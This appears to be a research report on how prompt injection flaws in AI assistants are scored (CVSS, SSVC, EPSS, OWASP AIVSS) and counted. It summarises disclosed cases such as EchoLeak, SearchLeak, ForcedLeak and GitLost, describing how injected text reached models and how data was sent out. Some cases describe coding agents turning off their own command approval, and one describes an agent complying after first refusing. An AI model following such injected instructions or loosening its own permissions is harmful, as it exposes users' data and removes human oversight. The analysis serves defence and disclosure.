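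Version 4.0 fits somewhat better because Attack Requirements covers attacks that may need several attempts against the same target, such as those that depend on precise timing. But it is still a yes-or-no choice. Scorers also use it for other conditions, such as the particular models in Kiro Web, so its presence in a vector does not necessarily mean that an attack is unreliable.

Including an injection's percentage success rate in the base score would also conflict with the purpose of the base metrics. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* says these metrics represent qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments, but the success rate can change when a vendor replaces the model, even if the rest of the product stays the same. The rate would fit better among the temporal metrics, an optional group for qualities that change over time. That group has a metric for the maturity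 of exploit code, but none for how often an attack succeeds against a particular model.

INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* explains that CVSS version 3.1 added a clear statement that the score measures severity, not risk, and warned against using it as the only tool for assessing risk. This is a fair answer to people who treat a score as a forecast, but it does not fully justify leaving out probability, because CVSS already lowers a score when an attack is difficult.

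### Harm through connected tools, and EchoLeak's two scores

Under version 3.1, scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something outside that component's security boundary. If an email assistant follows a stranger's instructions and deletes appointments from another company's calendar service, the scope has changed because the flaw is in the assistant but the harm is to the calendar. The boundary is harder to identify when one vendor supplies both the assistant and the calendar, or when the assistant acts with permissions the user gave it.

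EchoLeak shows what this choice can do to a score. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on six of the eight metrics in the EchoLeak record and disagreed on two:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity loss | Low | None |
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

The NVD's score is the sum of impact (3.60) and exploitability (3.89), which is 7.49 and rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft's score uses the changed-scope formula for impact, where L is the combined loss: 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵. L is 0.657, so the impact is 4.72. Adding the exploitability and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. EchoLeak is critical only with both of Microsoft's changes, since changing only the scope in the NVD's rating would give 8.6 and changing only the integrity rating would give 8.2.

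Microsoft has the stronger case on integrity, because the attacker's email controlled part of Copilot's answer and kept Copilot from listing the email as a source. Scope is more debatable. Copilot exposed files and messages in other Microsoft services, which supports Microsoft's choice. But Copilot was allowed to read them on the employee's behalf, and someone who treats Microsoft 365 as a single system could reasonably agree with the NVD.

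Microsoft's vector also includes temporal metrics, which reduce the score from 9.3 to 8.1 because exploit code was unproven and an official fix was available. Summaries of the flaw rarely include the lower score alongside the 9.3.

Version 4.0 avoids the argument over scope by having scorers rate losses in other systems directly. So far, scorers have made little use of this for prompt injection. VulnCheck recorded no loss in subsequent systems for Vibe-Trading, even though, according to its description, the attack could make the agent send requests to other servers. Amazon recorded none for the Strands environment tool, although stolen cloud credentials are mainly useful for getting into other systems.

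### When the effect depends on the customer

A CNA has to publish a single base score that applies to all customers, but an injection can do only what each customer's assistant has permission to do. That score is usually based on the worst case. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score in version 4.0 uses default values that assume the highest severity for anything that depends on current threats or a customer's environment.

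Customers can correct for this with CVSS's environmental metrics. Under version 3.1, they can multiply the weight of a loss by 1.5 if it matters especially to them, or by 0.5 if it matters little. The Strands environment tool, for example, has a base score of 6.5. A company whose agents hold production credentials could raise the confidentiality weight from 0.56 to 0.84, which gives an impact of 5.39 and a score of 8.3. A company that uses the tool only with test credentials could lower the weight to 0.28 and get 4.7. If an agent's machine held no secrets, the company could change the confidentiality loss to none, and the score would be 0.

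To make these adjustments, the company has to know what its agents can reach, which is hard because users may connect new tools or grant wider access without telling the security team. The company also can't tell from the published vector which permissions affect the severity. VulnCheck gave LangAlpha and Vibe-Trading the same score of 8.8, although LangAlpha's commands ran in a sandbox (an isolated workspace) and Vibe-Trading's ran as root. The theft of secrets from LangAlpha's workspace could justify a high rating for some customers, but others may have kept nothing valuable there.

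### How far scorers agree

People also score ordinary software flaws inconsistently. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an experiment by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they reassessed the same vulnerabilities. The Attack Vector and Privileges Required metrics were especially prone to error.

NVD analysts have compared their own choices with those of CNAs, metric by metric. Alignment was 82.2% for Microsoft (NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation*, 2025) and 78.9% for Trend Micro (NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc*, 2025). In one Trend Micro record, the company thought an attacker needed low privileges and the NVD analyst thought none were necessary. Scorers can agree on most metrics and still reach different scores. EchoLeak's scorers agreed on 75% of the metrics, and their scores were 1.8 points apart.

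Jafarikhah and colleagues tested whether language models could do the scoring. They gave six models the written descriptions from more than 31,000 CVE records and had them choose a value for each metric. They left out the CVE numbers to keep the models from recalling the published scores. GPT-5, the most accurate overall, matched the published value 79% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common value. On Attack Complexity, GPT-5 beat that strategy by less than one percentage point.

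An accuracy of 79% per metric can still produce many wrong severity scores. If GPT-5's mistakes on different metrics were independent, it would get all eight metrics right for about 15% of vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes tend to occur together.

The models often failed on the same records, and all six got the availability loss wrong for 28.7% of them. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute such failures largely to descriptions that omit necessary details, such as whether a user must do anything. EchoLeak's one-sentence description, for example, doesn't indicate that an employee had to query Copilot. Some of the published scores may also be wrong, but the researchers had to treat them as correct.

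None of this research looks at prompt injection separately. Agreement may well be worse there, because scorers have fewer established examples to follow.

### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft introduced a separate scale for AI flaws in August 2023. Microsoft (2023) intended it to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss the impact of a report. An engineer who receives a prompt injection report works through roughly these steps:

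1. Decide whether the attack has a security impact. Problems with a model's content go through a separate process.
2. Check whether the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf.
3. If so, rate the flaw Critical if the victim does not have to do anything, and Important if the victim must click at least once.
4. Consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

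EchoLeak is Critical by this table, which matches Microsoft's CVSS score. The Vikunja flaw would also be Critical, because a malicious project title could make another developer's agent run commands without a click, but VulnCheck scored it 3.7, which is low. VulnCheck scored the REMS flaw, a system prompt leak, 4.3, which is medium, while Microsoft does not consider system prompt extraction a vulnerability.

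The table is quick to use and focuses on what the attacker gains, but it relies heavily on whether the victim has to click. An attack that needs one click on a convincing link may succeed more often than a zero-click attack that the model usually ignores. The fourth step could correct for this, but Microsoft does not explain how much weight it gives to ease of exploitation.

Press reports may not follow the table either. Windows Central's *A critical Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* describes an attack in which a user clicks a link and Copilot then searches their email and leaks what it finds. On Microsoft's scale, this attack would be Important rather than Critical because it requires a click.

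Microsoft decides whether content problems such as hate speech or instructions for weapons are in scope but doesn't rate their severity. Intigriti, a bug bounty company, makes a similar distinction for CVSS in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. It considers CVSS suitable when an injection makes a customer service chatbot look up someone else's order, because this breaches the other customer's confidentiality. It considers CVSS unsuitable for biased or harmful answers, where the damage is to people or a company's reputation.

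### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. It released version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS treats an agent's abilities as something that amplifies an ordinary flaw. Spektion, a security company, describes its ingredients, which a scorer would assemble in this way:

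1. Score the underlying flaw with CVSS 4.0.
2. Rate the agent on ten amplification factors and combine the ratings into an Agentic AI Risk Score.
3. Apply a threat multiplier.
4. Apply a mitigation factor for the protections in place.

The resulting score should reflect what the agent can do and access in a particular environment, which a base CVSS score cannot. That would help in scoring a flaw like the one in the Strands environment tool, where the damage depends on the customer's credentials.

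AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so every disputed choice in that score carries over. Vibe-Trading would start at 8.7 and Vikunja at 2.1, before the scorer considers how powerful their agents are. The scorer must then make at least ten more judgements, some of which may count the same thing twice. For example, an agent's ability to run commands already affects the CVSS impact ratings.

OWASP acknowledges a weakness in the arithmetic with a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. Adding and multiplying ordinal numbers can produce a result that looks precise but means little, because ordinal numbers only put things in order. An 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 8 to 9.

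OWASP's ranking of agent risks also shows how much a severity rating can depend on the category a scorer picks. It lists ten risks from most to least severe, as judged by experts. Tool misuse, which OWASP says can result from hidden prompts, ranks first, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions ranks last. An indirect injection that makes an agent misuse a tool fits both categories, and OWASP acknowledges that its categories overlap.

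*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate system, developed from more than 1,200 entries in the AI Incident Database. The system multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts for factors such as regulation and deployment. Including likelihood fills an obvious gap in CVSS, but incidents in a public database are a poor guide to how often an injection would work against a given product.

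### SSVC labels

CISA's short assessments in CVE records use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a series of questions. CISA's analysts answer three of them in the record, labelled Exploitation (none, proof of concept or active), Automatable (yes if an attacker could reliably automate the attack, otherwise no) and Technical Impact (partial or total).

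An organisation also gives its own answer about how badly an attack would affect its work and the public. It then follows a decision tree to one of four recommendations, from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately. The method doesn't add the answers together, so it avoids the arithmetic problem in AIVSS.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 score | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
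| EchoLeak | 9.3 (Microsoft) | None | Yes | Total |
| CVE-2026-24307, another Microsoft 365 Copilot leak | 9.3 | None | No | Total |
| Vibe-Trading | 8.8 | None | No | Total |
| LangAlpha | 8.8 | Proof of concept | No | Total |
| Strands environment tool | 6.5 | None | No | Partial |
| Vikunja | 3.7 | None | No | Partial |

CISA's labels add some information to the scores. They distinguish LangAlpha, which had a public demonstration, from Vibe-Trading, for which CISA recorded none. They also give some support to VulnCheck's view that Vikunja's flaw was less damaging than Vibe-Trading's.

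They also involve judgement. According to the record's change history, CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact as partial, then changed it to total within three days. The Automatable label is the closest any of these records come to a statement about reliability, but CISA gives no reasons for it. CISA answered yes for EchoLeak and no for the other Copilot leak, in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026). It also answered no for Vibe-Trading, although an attacker could put the same instructions on many web pages. The difference may be that an attacker can email a chosen victim but has to wait for an agent to visit a web page.

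### EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that someone, anywhere, will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A statistical model learns from past attacks which kinds of vulnerability attackers tend to use, based on factors such as the product and whether exploit code is public. It produces a new estimate for each CVE number every day. EPSS does not estimate how likely a given attempt is to succeed.

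On 16 November 2026, EPSS gave EchoLeak a probability of 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of other vulnerabilities. The ranking makes the risk look much greater than the probability does, because most vulnerabilities have very low estimates.

The estimate is also strange because Microsoft had fixed the flaw for every customer about eighteen months earlier, leaving the original attack with no targets. Sorting vulnerabilities by EPSS alone would put EchoLeak ahead of many flaws that attackers could still use.

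A deeper problem is that EPSS learns from records of past attacks, which come largely from detection systems that recognise known attack patterns in network traffic. A prompt injection can be an ordinary-looking email with wording no attacker has used before, and its effects may occur entirely on a vendor's servers. If detection systems seldom catch such attacks, EPSS will tend to underestimate their likelihood.

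## What disclosed cases show about exposure

Once a vendor has fixed a flaw, the researchers who found it usually publish how the attacker's text reached the model and where the stolen data went, details that a severity score leaves out. These accounts are the best public evidence of exposure, the extent to which attackers can reach a product in use and make it do harm. But they are a biased sample, because researchers choose what to attack and seldom write about attacks that failed.

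### SearchLeak

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, was an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The page's address could contain the user's query, and Copilot treated that text as a prompt. An attacker could put a prompt in a link to Microsoft's own website and send the link to an employee. A single click made Copilot run the prompt with the employee's access to email, calendar and files.

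The prompt had Copilot find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. To prevent this kind of attack, Microsoft wrapped each answer so that the browser would show any web code in it as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer while generating it, and the wrapping came only at the end, after the browser had requested the image. The page's content security policy would have blocked an image from the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from an address the user supplies, so Bing passed the subject line on to the attacker.

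Varonis notes that the theft needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. Varonis does not say which ones Microsoft fixed.

The SearchLeak demonstration extracted only a subject line, though subject lines often contain security codes. Varonis infers from Copilot's permissions that an attacker could also have taken salary records or acquisition plans. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstration. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although the severity table Microsoft published in 2023 gives a lower rating to attacks that need a click.

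### Ten cases from 2025 and 2026

| Case and product | Way in | Within reach | Way out | CVE number | Report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Work email and files | Image fetched through Teams | CVE-2025-32711 | About 4 months |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | Email, calendar, files | Image fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-42824 | Unknown |
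| ReLeak (images), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Work email and files | Image fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 12–16 weeks |
| ReLeak (documents), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Work email and files | Link in a saved document | CVE-2026-124132 | 12–15 weeks |
| ReLeak (code), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Work email and files | Code that contacted an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 4–7 weeks |
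| CoSnitch, Microsoft Copilot Personal | Link | Connected email, files and calendar | Copilot's own web requests | CVE-2026-24301 | About 8 months |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Public web form | Customer records | Expired domain on the approved list | None reported | 6 weeks |
| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce | Public web form | Customer records | Domain name lookup | None reported | 7–11 weeks |
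| GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Source code or web page | Developer's computer | None needed, as the agent runs commands | CVE-2025-53773 | About 6 weeks |
| Cursor | Slack message | Developer's computer | None needed, as the agent runs commands | CVE-2025-54135 | About 3 weeks |

In the disclosed cases, the injected prompts all arrived through ordinary business channels. A company cannot stop accepting email or sales enquiries, which helps to explain why vendors have so often responded by blocking the routes attackers could use to extract data.

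### How data gets out

The image route is older than any case in the table. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, traces it to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it to take data from a Bing assistant. At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, Zenity's Michael Bargury showed that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks later used images again.

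Because of Copilot's restrictions on images, all three attacks had to relay the request through a trusted service (Teams for EchoLeak and Bing for the two later attacks). Any service on a vendor's approved list can become a relay if it fetches outside addresses on request. Varonis advises security teams to review their lists for such services, which is easier than predicting what a malicious email might look like.

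Other attacks use the product's own tools. In CoSnitch, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, the injected prompt contained instructions to put the stolen data in a web address and summarise the page there. Copilot then contacted the attacker's server, as it does with any site that a user wants summarised. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an agent that outsiders could email. The agent had access to customer records and could send email, so the attacker needed no further trick to receive the records.

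SalesBleed sent stolen data out through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a name such as example.com. A DNS lookup sends the name to a server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive stolen data placed in the name, even if no page loads. Rehberger had used DNS lookups to get data out of two coding agents, Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer, in 2025.

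Some attacks cause harm without sending data out. In May 2026, the security company Permiso disclosed ChatGPhish, in which text hidden in a web page appears in ChatGPT's summary of that page. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself. It puts an attacker's message where the user expects ChatGPT's answer, so the harm depends on the user believing the message.

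CoSnitch could also plant lasting instructions. When Copilot summarised a malicious page, hidden text could add an entry to the user's permanent memory, which Copilot consults in every later conversation. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) warns that such an entry survives a password change and stays until the user deletes it. A patch that only blocks new entries would not remove existing ones.

Most of these attacks follow instructions fixed in advance, so the attacker has to guess what is worth taking. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) removed that limit with a malicious document that opened a two-way channel into the victim's Copilot session. The attacker could send a prompt, read the answer and use it to choose the next prompt.

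### Prompts the user never wrote

SearchLeak was one of three Copilot flaws that Varonis disclosed in 2026, and each attack began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) described the earliest flaw, which was in Copilot Personal. CoSnitch affected the same consumer product and used an undocumented setting that made a prompt in a link run as soon as the page loaded. Varonis learned about the setting by asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. One of Copilot's technical explanations described the setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it.

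Varonis found another one-click data leak, called RovoBlast, in the AI assistant of the software company Atlassian. The assistant can connect to Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, so a single link could put services from several companies at risk.

When a link submits a prompt, the model receives the attacker's words as the user's own request. Better separation of trusted and untrusted text would not stop this, because even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would follow that request. The flaw is in the surrounding software, which runs the prompt without checking that the user wanted to send it. Engineers can fix this completely by having the user read and confirm any prompt that arrives in a link.

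A similar mistake affected Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks by faking a mouse click. Some tasks read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking.

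The attack on Claude for Chrome was not a prompt injection as defined here, because the other extension supplied a fake click and no instructions. Checking that the click was real would have helped, but a better filter for malicious text would not have. Constantin treats this and three other attacks published in July 2026 as one flaw, which goes too far, at least for Claude for Chrome.

### Coding agents

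A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. Most products ask the developer to approve each command, but in 2025 several products let the agent edit files without approval, including files that controlled what the agent was allowed to do.

Rehberger demonstrated the problem in GitHub Copilot. Instructions hidden in a source file made the agent turn off command approval in the settings of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The agent could then run any command the attacker wanted. Aim Security, which also found EchoLeak, attacked Cursor through a Slack message. The agent read the message through a connector and added an entry to a file listing the programs that Cursor should start, and Cursor started the new program without waiting for the developer. Rehberger found versions of the same flaw in Amp, another coding agent, and in Amazon's Kiro. The Kiro Web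 record of November 2026 concerns a different, later flaw.

The same gap in four products suggests a weak design rather than four unrelated mistakes. But these are not four independent pieces of evidence, because Cursor and Kiro use the same open-source code as Visual Studio Code and inherited some of its settings files. The fix for each product is to require approval before an agent changes its own permissions.

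Other coding cases depend on how much the agent can read. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) reports that an outsider could file an issue in an organisation's public repository and make the agent leak code from its private ones. The agent initially refused, but complied when a single word was added to the request. It could reach the private code because the workflow had permanent read access to every repository in the organisation. An agent with access to only the public repository would have had nothing private to leak.

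Like the earlier attack on GitHub's connector, GitLost used a public issue to reach private repositories.

#### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger published many of the coding-agent findings in August 2025 in his "Month of AI Bugs" series, which had a new post nearly every day. It covered more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Devin and Windsurf. Some vendors fixed the flaws within weeks, but the Devin flaws had no fix when Rehberger published them more than 120 days after reporting them.

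Rehberger tested many products with the same skill and similar methods, so his results are easier to compare than those in a collection of unrelated reports. The series is strong evidence that these weaknesses were widespread among coding agents in mid-2025. But he set out to publish bugs, not to test a random sample and report every result. The series therefore can't be used to estimate the share of coding agents that were vulnerable, and a product's absence from it is no evidence that the product was safe.

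### Repeat findings

Microsoft patched SearchLeak by mid-June 2026. Faisal reports that Cato, which now employs the EchoLeak team, sent Microsoft its three ReLeak findings between 29 July and 20 August. One of them again used Bing to fetch an image from an outside server, so another team had found a way to get data out of the same product within about two months of SearchLeak's publication.

Microsoft may have fixed SearchLeak by changing how Copilot handles links or displays answers, without changing Bing, or it may have closed one Bing feature while Cato found another. Either way, SearchLeak stopped working, but part of its route remained usable. A vendor can stop an attack that needs several weaknesses by fixing just one, but the weaknesses it leaves in place can become part of the next attack.

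The case of Salesforce's Agentforce gives clearer evidence because public accounts identify the fix. Agentforce agents help staff with sales and customer service. Many companies have a "Web-to-Lead" form on their website that sends what visitors type directly to the customer database.

- In 2025, Noma Security hid instructions in such a form. When an employee later used the agent, it sent customer data to a web domain that was still on Salesforce's approved list although its registration had expired, so an attacker could have bought it. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) gives the timeline, from the report on 28 July to the fix on 8 September. Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses.
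- In April 2026, Capsule Security extracted data through public forms from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and both vendors issued patches. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) counts this as an incident involving direct harm, but what it describes is a security company's discovery.
- In June 2026, Zenity reported SalesBleed. The instructions again came through a Web-to-Lead form, and the data left by DNS lookup, which got round the trusted-address control. Salesforce fixed this on 18 August, according to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

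Three companies got in through public forms in about a year. Salesforce's first fix blocked the address used in ForcedLeak but did not stop the agent from following instructions in a customer record. The second closed the gap used in SalesBleed, but nothing in Poireault's account suggests that it changed how the agent reads records. A fourth team would therefore have good reason to start with the same form.

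Researchers have also attacked Google's Gemini through calendar invitations more than once. In August 2025, researchers working with the security company SafeBreach showed that instructions in an invitation could make Gemini operate lights, windows and a boiler in a test home when the user asked about the day's schedule. Google added defences. In January 2026, Miggo Security used an invitation to make Gemini write a summary of private meetings into a new calendar entry that an outsider could read. Miggo's attack did not require a connected home, only that Gemini could create calendar events.

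Repeated findings of this kind show where a product is weak. The three Agentforce findings, for example, point to one design decision that is still in place. A count of vulnerabilities cannot show this, because three CVE records for one product might describe three unrelated coding mistakes that have all been fixed. A customer who counted CVE records would also have missed ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, since neither has a reported CVE number.

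A repeated flaw does not always mean that a fix failed. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt, so the two flaws existed at the same time. Researchers also try published methods on other products, which takes little effort. Ravia told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce, and that this class of flaw was never confined to Microsoft. A run of similar findings may therefore reflect researchers' interest as much as any change in the products.

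### Time to fix

The known repair times in the table range from about three weeks for Cursor to about eight months for CoSnitch. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* confirms Varonis' dates for CoSnitch, which was reported in December 2025 and fixed on 18 August 2026. Every vendor in the table can evidently repair a demonstrated route within months, but the figures are a poor basis for ranking vendors.

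ReLeak allows the fairest comparison because one team reported all three flaws to one vendor within about three weeks. Microsoft fixed the code flaw in at most seven weeks, but took at least twelve weeks to fix the image flaw and nearly as long to fix the document flaw. It had rated the code flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, so it may have dealt with the most serious flaw first. The code flaw may also have been simpler to fix. Restoring a sandbox's network block affects few users, whereas changing how Bing fetches images or how Microsoft processes documents could break features that many people rely on.

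Any list of completed fixes leaves out the slowest cases. Antipov (2026) reported in *Минус половина бюджета за клик. Встречайте новый метод автоматического взома через Copilot* on 1 August that Microsoft had still not fully fixed another Copilot flaw 144 days after learning of it. An average of repair times would exclude that flaw until Microsoft finished fixing it, making the company look faster than it was. Averages would also omit Rehberger's unfixed Devin findings.

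The end date also marks different events. Microsoft's ReLeak fixes protected every customer at once, whereas Cursor's three weeks end when the corrected version became available for developers to install. To know how long the danger lasted, a customer would need to add the time before discovery, which can't be determined from these accounts.

### Which products researchers choose

Seven of the ten cases in the table concern products from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, but this doesn't show that Microsoft's assistants are the least secure. Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a company's email and files, so a successful attack on it makes news. Microsoft also assigns CVE numbers to critical flaws in its hosted services, which makes its cases easier to find than those of a vendor that fixes flaws silently.

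Flaws are easier to find in a product that researchers already know. After finding EchoLeak, researchers could use what they had learned about Copilot to look for the ReLeak flaws. Varonis found SearchLeak by trying a method from Reprompt, which affected the consumer version of Copilot, on the business version. A small vendor's assistant may not have been studied this closely. If nobody has published an attack on it, the reason could be that it is well built, that nobody has looked, or that its vendor asked the finder to keep quiet.

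Several of the companies that found these vulnerabilities, including Varonis and Zenity, sell protection for AI products, which gives them a reason to publish successful attacks. A team that spends months testing an assistant and finds no vulnerability has little to publish. Successful teams rarely report how many attempts they needed, so a published demonstration shows that the attack worked at least once in the researchers' own set-up, but not that it would usually work in a customer's.

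The disclosed cases also cannot show how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Similarly, if two teams independently found ten flaws each in a product and five were the same, the estimate would be 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20 flaws in all. This calculation fails for disclosed flaws because the vendor removes each reported flaw before the next team looks, so the second team finds few or none of the same flaws whether the product has ten left or a thousand. The teams are also not independent, since each reads what the others publish.

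A company choosing between two assistants can still use the disclosed cases by checking each product for the conditions that recur in them. It can ask whether text from strangers reaches the model, whether the agent can change its own permissions, whether a link can submit a prompt, and which services on the approved list fetch outside addresses. The answers describe the current product, including routes that no researcher has yet tried.

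## What vulnerability counts contain, and why they mislead

Companies that sell security products often use the number of published vulnerabilities to show how dangerous AI has become. The totals range from a few dozen to more than 6,000, mainly because the people who produce them count different things, and none of the totals measures how many flaws exist.

### How the definition sets the total

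The largest total comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. They counted 6,086 AI-related CVE records from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025. The researchers searched a database of 330,239 records for AI keywords, had a language model check the matches, and sorted the results into eight overlapping categories.

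Just over half of the records (3,127) are in the category for graphics processors and other AI hardware. Most of these are memory errors in Nvidia's drivers and similar low-level software, and are unrelated to the text a model reads. The category for LLM tools and applications has 1,243 records, and its most common problems are also familiar ones, such as code injection. Prompt injection has no category of its own.

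The sorting also contains at least one error. Girnus and colleagues count 102 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, the programs that connect tools to AI assistants, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven must date from 2023 or earlier, but Anthropic only introduced MCP in 2024. Either the model misclassified those seven or the yearly figures are wrong.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, applied a narrower definition to about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. In a group of AI agents, one proposed a category for each record and another criticised the choice. The categories were records unrelated to AI, ordinary flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and "adversarial AI", meaning attacks aimed at the AI itself. About 1.05% of the records (roughly 1,340) were ordinary flaws in AI software, and 0.52% (roughly 670) were adversarial. Prompt injection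 belongs in the adversarial category, along with attacks such as poisoning a model's training data.

The two AI categories together make up 1.57% of Maugeri's records. The share in TrendAI's figures for the same years is 3.3%. Excluding everything tagged as hardware would halve the TrendAI total, so hardware probably explains much of the gap.

Small error rates also matter a lot when a category is this rare. If Maugeri's agents had wrongly flagged one in 400 non-AI records as adversarial, they would have added about 315 false entries, nearly half of the 670. Maugeri recommends also giving classifiers the full security advisories, because the CVE list leaves out much of the detail.

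HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, says valid reports of prompt injection rose 540% in a year (HackerOne, 2025), but it does not publish the total. That could be a rise from 5 reports to 32 or from 500 to 3,200. Its full study, the *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), covers July 2024 to June 2025. A chart in the study is captioned "Number of reports, by vulnerability type" but shows only percentage changes. HackerOne does give numbers for older kinds of flaw, such as 13,197 valid reports of cross-site scripting.

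Researchers also had many more AI products to test. The number of programmes with AI in scope rose 270%, from about 300 to 1,121. Prompt injection reports grew 6.4-fold and programmes 3.7-fold, so reports per programme rose by about 73%. The share of surveyed researchers who work on AI roughly doubled over the same period, from 9% to 19%, which could account for the rest of the increase. This comparison is rough, partly because HackerOne's programme total also includes any programme that received a valid AI report, so a rise in reports can itself raise the total.

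The 540% figure also later appeared without its definition. When HackerOne (2026) launched a prompt injection testing service in March, its headline described the figure as a surge in "AI vulnerabilities", although valid AI reports as a whole had risen 210%.

The narrowest count includes only CVE records labelled CWE-1427, the CWE entry for prompt injection. In early December 2026, that entry listed 32 records. Even this count varies between databases. The CWE-1427 page on vuln.today lists 17, the newest dated 6 November, although at least 25 of the 32 were public by then.

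| What the total includes | Period | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Records labelled CWE-1427 | Up to 3 December 2026 | 32 |
| "Adversarial AI" (Maugeri) | 2021–2025 | About 670 |
| LLM tools and applications (Girnus and colleagues) | 2025 | 756 |
| All AI-related records (Maugeri) | 2021–2025 | About 2,000 |
| All AI-related records (Girnus and colleagues) | 2025 | 2,130 |
| All AI-related records (Girnus and colleagues) | 2018–2025 | 6,086 |

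### An audit of the CWE-1427 list

A list of 32 records is short enough to check by hand. The table sorts 28 of them by the flaw they describe.

| Flaw described | Records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 15 | Vibe-Trading, Vikunja, OpenHuman |
| Direct prompt injection | 1 | REMS |
| Prompt injection, source of the text unclear | 8 | Strands Agents Tools, Microsoft Edge for iOS |
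| Mainly an ordinary software flaw in an AI tool | 2 | MCP Calculate Server, Lavish |
| No evident link to a language model | 2 | IBM i, a Johnson Controls installer |

The IBM i flaw lets a logged-in user run their own code with administrator privileges, because the operating system calls a program library without specifying which one. The Johnson Controls flaw lets an attacker make an installer load the wrong file. Both labels are probably typing errors for CWE-427, which is one digit shorter and covers programs that look for their files in places an attacker can control. That description fits both flaws.

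The Johnson Controls mistake also appears in the record's description, which repeats the title of CWE-1427, including the words "LLM prompting". A keyword search for AI vulnerabilities would therefore find the record too.

MCP Calculate Server is a calculator for AI assistants. It passed mathematical expressions to a function that runs any code it receives, so anyone who could send it an expression could run commands, with or without a language model. This flaw's CVSS score of 9.8 is the highest any CNA gave to the 28 flaws. Lavish, an editor, ran a local server that did not check who was contacting it. A malicious website could use the server to read files on the user's computer and send prompts to an AI agent. The missing check is the main flaw, and the prompt injection is one of its consequences.

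Four of the 28 records are therefore not mainly about prompt injection. The records missing from the list are a bigger problem. *CWE-1427*, a page in an unofficial vulnerability database, gives the full list from spring 2026, when it had only seven records. EchoLeak and the 2025 GitHub Copilot and Cursor flaws were not among them. SearchLeak, published in June 2026, was not on the CWE list in mid-October, when the list had grown to 19 records.

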